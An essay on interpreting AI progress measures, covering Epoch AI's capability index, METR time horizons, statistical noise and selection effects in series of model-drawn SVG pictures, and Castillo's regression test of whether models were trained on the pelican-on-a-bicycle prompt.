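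Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It says the slope of the trend means nothing by itself, but that a change in the slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

The claim of equal steps depends on Epoch AI's S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 10% to 20% on a test takes about twice as much capability as going from 45% to 55%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which both gains take the same amount of capability. The line fitted the scores just as well, so the data can't show which steps are equal.

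Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall trend, because models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ECI scores. Lewis is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, whether it tests chess puzzles or programming.

People's impressions don't match the index very well either. The original paper estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, but many people were less impressed by the second step. The researchers suggested that the many releases in between had made the change less noticeable, or that they had too little data on the early models. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the sizes of the steps come from the statistical model.

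The index is more useful for prediction. When it launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 is a small test of this relationship. It scores 5.0 points above Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, so the expected horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 590 minutes. METR measured 719 minutes, which is close given how uncertain horizons of that length are.

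This partly answers Lizka's objection by giving ECI points a practical meaning. A gain of 14 points a year corresponds to nearly three doublings in the length of software tasks, or about a sevenfold increase. But the conversion doesn't show that ECI points are equal amounts of capability. Each 5-point step adds more hours than the one before, so points and hours can't both be equal units of capability.

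### When several scales show a speed-up

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the three main AI companies each have a safety threshold that depends on AI accelerating its own development. The paper proposes measuring this acceleration with the ECI, and argues that benchmark scores are currently the only workable option. It would compare new models with a trend from a fixed period, because steady acceleration would keep raising a moving baseline and the threshold might never be triggered.

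Another reply to the Y-axis essay is that a change of slope can be informative if it appears on several scales. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Epoch AI later estimated the rates on the ECI at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

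A sudden change of slope should be taken more seriously than a gradual one, because some rescaling can always straighten a gentle curve. If the slope suddenly doubles at 135 points, a smooth rescaling stretches the steps just below and just above 135 by almost the same factor, so the slope still doubles there. But frontier models come out months apart, which makes a sudden change hard to distinguish from a gradual one. Epoch AI found that several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the data well. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the slope rose by 90% in April 2024 on the ECI and by 40% in October 2024 on the time horizon. The detection method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave false alarms in 38% of tests on artificial data that contained no acceleration.

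The argument also fails if the scale switches from one kind of test to another at the point where the slope changes. Lewis suspects that this happens in both the ECI and the time horizon. Many new benchmarks came out from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and their curves are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. METR's tasks include a group of very short ones and a group of longer ones, and the trend bends roughly where models finish the short tasks and move on to the longer ones. Both records may therefore show a speed-up because evaluators began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a switch, shows no acceleration.

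Epoch AI has a different explanation for WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. Lewis admits that the evidence for a seam is far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if reasoning models really had improved faster. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can easily check answers. Their agreement is decent evidence of a speed-up in those fields, but it is weaker evidence than three independent results would be and provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

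### Human working hours as a unit

Working hours have a true zero and a constant unit, but treating them as a direct measure of capability leads to a conclusion that Lewis finds absurd. The update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes to a horizon of 293, so this one update would count as more progress than all earlier progress in AI combined. The same is true of any quantity that more than doubles in one step, because the increase is larger than the previous total. Measured in doublings, the update was an increase of about 1.3.

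Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs rises very quickly as a task gets harder for them. On METR's tasks, completing another 6% of the set corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. On a graph, the share of tasks completed therefore follows a fairly straight line, while the time horizon in hours, based on the same results, curves steeply upwards.

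The hours also depend on who does the work. METR found that, on work from maintaining its own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to do the timed tasks. Using faster people's times for every task might turn a ten-hour horizon into a one-hour one. But the doubling time wouldn't change if the times for all tasks fell by the same factor, so the rate of growth is more reliable than the number of hours.

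A model's time horizon would become infinite if the model never failed at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, even if it was not infinitely capable. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time between a machine's failures, which goes to infinity as reliability approaches 100%.

Hours are still the natural unit for someone who wants to know how long a job they can hand over to a model. For the wider effects of AI, Lewis considers money the least bad measure. The price people will pay for an upgrade shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is.

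## What a reader may conclude from a sequence of outputs

A row of drawings has no units, so nobody can misread its scale in the ways that Lizka describes for benchmark scores. But readers can still conclude too much from it. Suppose that someone sends the same prompt to every new release for several years and publishes the results in order of date, and the later pictures look better. A reader might draw any of these five conclusions, which run roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest:

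| Conclusion | What else must be true | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A model could do this once | The model really made the picture from the prompt shown | A transcript, or a similar result when someone else tries |
| Later releases usually do better at this task | The pictures are typical, and the conditions and standards stayed the same | Several unselected outputs from each release, judged together |
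| Later releases do better at similar tasks | The gain doesn't come from training on this one prompt | New prompts of the same kind |
| Later releases are more capable in general | Models that are good at this task are still good at other things | The same models' results on unrelated tests |
| One current model is better than another | The test suits both models equally, and the gap is larger than chance would produce | Many outputs from both, on the kind of work the reader needs |

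A single good picture shows that a model could draw it, as long as the picture is genuine. A bad result is much weaker evidence that a model can't draw something, because the model may succeed at another setting, as Willison found with Claude Fable 5.2.

Readers also need to know how much help the model had. In November 2026, Willison used Gemini 4 Neon to make a poster about the kakapo, a flightless parrot, and found the result "pretty solid". He had asked for a more realistic face and pointed out twice that some text didn't fit, partly because the model couldn't see the poster it was drawing. Someone who saw only the finished poster might think Neon made it from a single prompt.

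### How chance affects the order

A reader needs to know how much one model's drawings vary before concluding that later releases usually draw better. In a made-up example, the quality of a model's drawings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each release raises the average by 0.5.

Suppose that the reader sees one drawing from each of two adjacent releases. The newer one should be 0.5 better on average, but both drawings vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, the chance that the worse model's drawing looks better is:

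Φ(−0.5 / 1.41) ≈ 36%

The first and fifth releases are four steps apart, or 2 points, so the chance for them is Φ(−2 / 1.41), or about 8%. Averaging several drawings from each release reduces the effect of luck. With n drawings from each:

chance of the wrong order = Φ(−gap × √(n / 2))

| Drawings from each release | Adjacent releases in the wrong order | First and fifth in the wrong order |
|---:|---:|---:|
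| 1 | 36% | 8% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 13% | Less than 0.001% |
| 22 | 5% | Practically never |

A row of ten releases with one drawing each has nine adjacent pairs. The later release would have the worse drawing in about three of them, on average. But if someone rated all ten drawings and fitted a straight line to the ratings, the line would slope downwards only about three times in a million. The row can therefore be very good evidence that models have improved at this task over the years without showing which of two neighbouring releases is better.

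Real models vary a lot between attempts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models suggested uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten wordings of the request, 100 times each. An automated scorer rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. Differences between one model's answers to the same prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variation in originality and 33.7% of the variation in the number of ideas. If the models' averages roughly follow a normal distribution, comparing one answer from each of two models would rank them in the wrong order on a given prompt about 13% of the time for originality and 20% for the number of ideas.

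Neighbouring releases would probably be harder to tell apart than the 12 models, which ranged from small open ones to the leading commercial ones. Scores for single drawings might also be less steady than the originality scores, because each originality score was an average over the roughly 48 ideas in an answer.

A series of drawings from one prompt is like a benchmark with one question. Ordinary benchmarks average over many questions, which removes much of the luck. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models, describes running each model three times on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The least steady benchmark, which had only 100 questions, had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

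Some models also vary more than others. On a test of counting objects in pictures, *DecoyCount* (2026) found that the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 percentage points, for GPT-6 Astra in one condition, to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. The paper counts two single runs as different only if they are at least 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, standard deviations apart. The 2-point gap between the first and fifth releases in the made-up example is below this threshold, and single runs of those two releases would reach it only about 29% of the time.

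### Picking the best picture

The calculations above assume that nobody chose the drawings for their quality. The best of ten drawings averages about 1.5 points better than the model's typical drawing, which is three times the real difference between adjacent releases. If a publisher shows the best of ten from the older release and the first attempt from the newer one, the older release will look better about 81% of the time.

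Choosing the best of ten drawings from both releases is fairer, because both get the same advantage. This would rank the releases in the wrong order about 27% of the time, which is better than comparing one drawing from each but worse than comparing the averages of all ten. The pictures would also show each release at its best rather than what a user will usually get.

Selection can distort a long series if the way outputs are selected changes over the years, as it has in Willison's. For Fable 5.2, he chose the best of four pelicans. If effort made no difference, choosing this way would add about 1 point in the made-up example, which is as much as two releases' worth of progress.

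*Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026), a test of quantum programming, shows how much selecting the best result can raise real scores. It reports each model's best result from seven configurations. For two models, the best was 5.8 percentage points above the model's average, and for most it was 1 to 4 points above. The paper therefore also reports the averages and warns that rankings of models with similar scores are only approximate.

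### Did the models learn to draw, or to draw pelicans?

If successive models draw better pelicans on bicycles, they may be improving at drawing with code, or only at drawing pelicans on bicycles. Both theories predict that the next pelican will be good, so more pelicans can't settle the question. Drawings of a heron on a skateboard could, because we would expect them to improve only under the first theory.

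Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the theory that all emeralds are green. It equally fits the theory that emeralds first examined after some future date will be blue. Reynolds argues that more test questions of the same narrow type often can't separate such theories, so an evaluator has to vary whatever the theories disagree about.

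Castillo did this in July 2026 to find out whether AI companies were training their models for Willison's test. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, including Willison's. Seven models from seven companies drew each prompt three times, producing 1,008 pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene in each picture from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

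Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 pairs. These rankings don't prove much about whether a company trained its model for the test, because pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycles. A model trained for the test could still draw pelicans worse than cats.

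Castillo used a regression to account for difficulty:

score = company + difficulty of the pair + extra for pelicans + extra for bicycles + extra for the exact pair + noise

The company term measures how well a company's model draws in general, and each of the 48 pairs has its own difficulty. Each company also has its own three extras, which show whether its model draws pelicans, bicycles or pelicans on bicycles better than the other terms predict. A company that had trained for the test should have positive extras.

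| Extra | Results across the seven companies | Smallest p-value for a positive extra |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans, on any vehicle | −0.11 to +0.14 | At least 0.25 |
| Bicycles, with any animal | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.022 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Pelicans on bicycles | Up to +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | 0.12 (GLM-5.2) |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one when there is no real effect. Only Gemini's result for bicycles has a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. But Castillo ran 21 tests, so he would expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. A standard correction for 21 tests lowers the limit to about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value is well above that.

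Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorised a particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other pair of animal and vehicle was unanimous. But 81% of all bicycle pictures and 78% of all pelican pictures faced right, as did 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters, so it isn't surprising that one of the 48 pairs was unanimous. Castillo concluded that there was little evidence of training for the pelican. Willison (2026) called the study excellent and admitted that his own spot checks with other animals had been much less thorough.

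### What Castillo's result leaves open

The study found no effect, but it could easily have missed a small boost because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale. Each company's result for the exact pair depends heavily on only three pictures. Castillo spent about $80 on the whole experiment, and more pictures would have narrowed the margins.

The study used one judge and didn't test whether it would give the same ratings twice. The judge also came from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models it rated. This family connection is less serious than it sounds, because a bias toward a company's style should raise all 48 of that company's scores, and the regression measures only differences within a company.

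The regression also can't detect a boost that all seven companies share. If they had all trained equally on pelicans on bicycles, the pair would look easier than it is, because the term for its difficulty would include the gain. The pair's low rank makes a large shared boost less likely, but nobody knows how low it would have ranked without one.

The biggest gap is that a reader cannot tell from the results whether a model was trained on drawings in general or is simply good, because such training would raise the scores of all 48 pairs. Castillo finds this kind of training more plausible than training on pelicans alone. A reader could still conclude that the model does better at similar tasks, since the practice would have made it better at drawing with code. But its pelicans would be weaker evidence that it had improved at anything else.

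Pelican pictures that a model picks up from the web by accident do not necessarily help it. Willison (2026) welcomed a project by Steve Cosman that publishes mislabelled pictures, including a bear on a snowboard under the heading "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1". He added that most of the pelicans he had published would also pollute the training data.

### Gally's thirty prompts

With Claude's help, Tom Gally wrote 30 prompts that differ more from the original than Castillo's, which all put an animal on a vehicle. Gally's prompts describe living things doing unlikely jobs, such as an octopus operating a pipe organ, a lobster polishing a harp and an orchid supporting a pergola. Willison reported in November 2025 that Gally had run them on nine leading models, and said the collection gave a good idea of which models were best at SVG art.

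Gally started a second run in 2026. By September, six models had drawn the first ten prompts, according to his site *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026). The site also shows results from ten models for 2025. Five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba) appear in both years, so readers can compare, for example, GPT-5.1's octopus with GPT-6 Astra's. The site shows every picture as the model returned it. The 2026 captions give the time and cost of each picture, which vary widely. A drawing of a giraffe assembling a grandfather clock cost 5 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.02 with Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra v2. The 2025 captions have neither figure, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from letting models work for longer.

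Ten drawings from ten prompts are better evidence about drawing in general than ten attempts at one prompt. Repeating a prompt reduces the effect of luck, but it can't show whether that prompt suits one of the models. In the plastic-bottle experiment by Haase and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro came first or second on all ten prompts. Grok 4.1 came first when the prompt described it as the most creative person on the planet, but fell as low as 11th on others. Such differences in how models responded to particular prompts accounted for 12.1% of the variation in originality, slightly more than the 10.6% from repeating a prompt.

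Gally's prompts have been public since 2025, so companies could train on them as well. The site's code includes a request that AI companies not train on its pages, but they can ignore it. An evaluator could reduce the risk by keeping some prompts for every run and adding new ones each year. If models improved much more on the old prompts than on the new ones, training on the old prompts would be a likely reason.

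### From drawing to general ability

Models may be getting clearly better at drawing with code without getting better at everything else. To conclude that they are improving more broadly, a reader needs separate evidence that models that draw well also do well at other tasks. Reynolds warns that two well-supported findings don't necessarily combine into a larger one, because they may concern different models, tasks or periods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that broader and more abstract conclusions depend on stronger assumptions, so they can fail in more ways.

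Willison found that the connection between the quality of a model's pelican drawings and the quality of the model mostly disappeared after about a year, so anyone who relies on a connection like this has to keep checking it with new models.

Google's Gemini 4 family allows a small check of whether drawings still match general ability. In November 2026, Willison judged Neon's pelicans better than Hydrogen's but worse than Carbon's. Google's announcement listed Artificial Analysis index scores of 61 for Neon, 60 for Carbon and 54 for Hydrogen. The pelican ranking therefore matched the index in placing Hydrogen last but reversed the top two. The one-point gap between Neon and Carbon is small, and Carbon used about twice as many output tokens as Neon on its high-effort pelican. Three models are also far too few to answer the question.

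A long record helps even less in choosing between current rival models, because the gap between them may be as small as the gap between adjacent releases. A reader who needs drawings should get many from each model on the same day, using varied prompts. Someone who needs legal research or code should test the models on that instead.

Reynolds illustrates this with a made-up law firm that tests an AI assistant on its own past cases. After lawyers review the assistant's memos, 1 in 200 memos about termination clauses still has a serious defect, compared with 18 in 200 about reasonable notice. Both are questions of employment law, but success on one doesn't carry over to the other. The firm also has little need for the developer's benchmark score in this decision, because its own test measures the work it wants done.

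### What readers can see for themselves

Readers can judge pictures for themselves and see how a model failed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's pelican at max effort had a good frame and feet on the pedals, but Willison noticed that both legs were on the same side of the bicycle. In Gally's first run, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp drew a steam engine that Willison described as "a floating brown pill", and Grok Code Fast 1 drew a green alien on grey blocks when asked for a sloth steering an excavator. A judge might give both of Gally's pictures 1 out of 5, even though the mistakes are quite different.

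An average score can hide large changes even on an ordinary benchmark. Reynolds gives the example of a 100-question test on which a model gains 0.2 points on half the questions and loses 0.2 on the other half, so its average doesn't change. Reynolds also cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions typically rose or fell by 6.8 points. Readers who can see the separate answers can tell where a model got worse.

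But people's standards change. In November 2025, Willison's favourite pelican was GPT-5's, which was clearly pedalling a bicycle with all the right parts. Ten months later, after seeing GPT-6 Astra's pelican, he wrote that the best one from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5, was "still pretty clearly a bunch of abstract shapes". Perhaps Sol drew worse than GPT-5, but Willison may also have become harder to impress. To find out, people could judge the old and new pictures together, in random order and without the models' names.

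Removing the models' names may not prevent bias, because a judge who knows the series well might recognise the pictures and be influenced by the company's reputation. Willison says each family of models has "a definite signature", and he has used pelican pictures to guess which company made an unnamed preview model.

Readers can also mistake an attractive picture for a skilful one. Scarves, sailor hats and baskets of fish make a pelican more charming, but the prompt doesn't ask for them. Willison found that Fable 5.1's best pelican had less flair than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, then pointed out that he hadn't asked for flair. A judge could first check whether the picture meets the prompt's requirements, such as a recognisable pelican riding a bicycle with a connected frame, and rate the style separately.

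Automated judges have a similar weakness. The scorer that Haase and colleagues used tended to give longer ideas higher marks, with a correlation of 0.35. When they adjusted for length, Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place, but a reasoning version of Qwen3 rose from sixth to third.

### What a caption should state

Many of these problems are easier to spot if the caption gives six facts:

| Fact | Why readers need it |
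|---|---|
| Exact prompt | One word can change the task. Castillo wrote "plane", and models often drew the animal standing on a flat surface instead of flying an aircraft. |
| Date | The same model name may refer to a different version later. |
| Exact model | Gally's captions say "DeepSeek V4 Pro", and only the file names show that it was the 0813 version. Castillo had tested a model with the same name in July. |
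| Settings | One model's pelicans can differ greatly between low and max effort, as Fable 5.1's did. |
| Number of attempts | A first attempt and the best of ten aren't comparable. |
| Selection rule | Readers need to know whether they are seeing the first picture, the best one or a random one. |

The website Frogs (2026) comes close to this. It prompts every model for "an SVG of a frog with a Habsburg jaw", a jutting lower jaw named after the European royal family. Each model gets three attempts a month, and the site shows all of them without selecting among them. In August 2026 it had 42 drawings from 14 models, each with its run number, date and drawing time. The captions don't give the reasoning effort. The site plans to test models every month, so it can also show whether drawings from the same named model change over time.

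A full caption can be short, as in this example for a made-up model: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. Example Model 3.2 (version 0114), 20 January 2027, company's API, high effort, no tools. First of three attempts, chosen in advance; the other two are linked."
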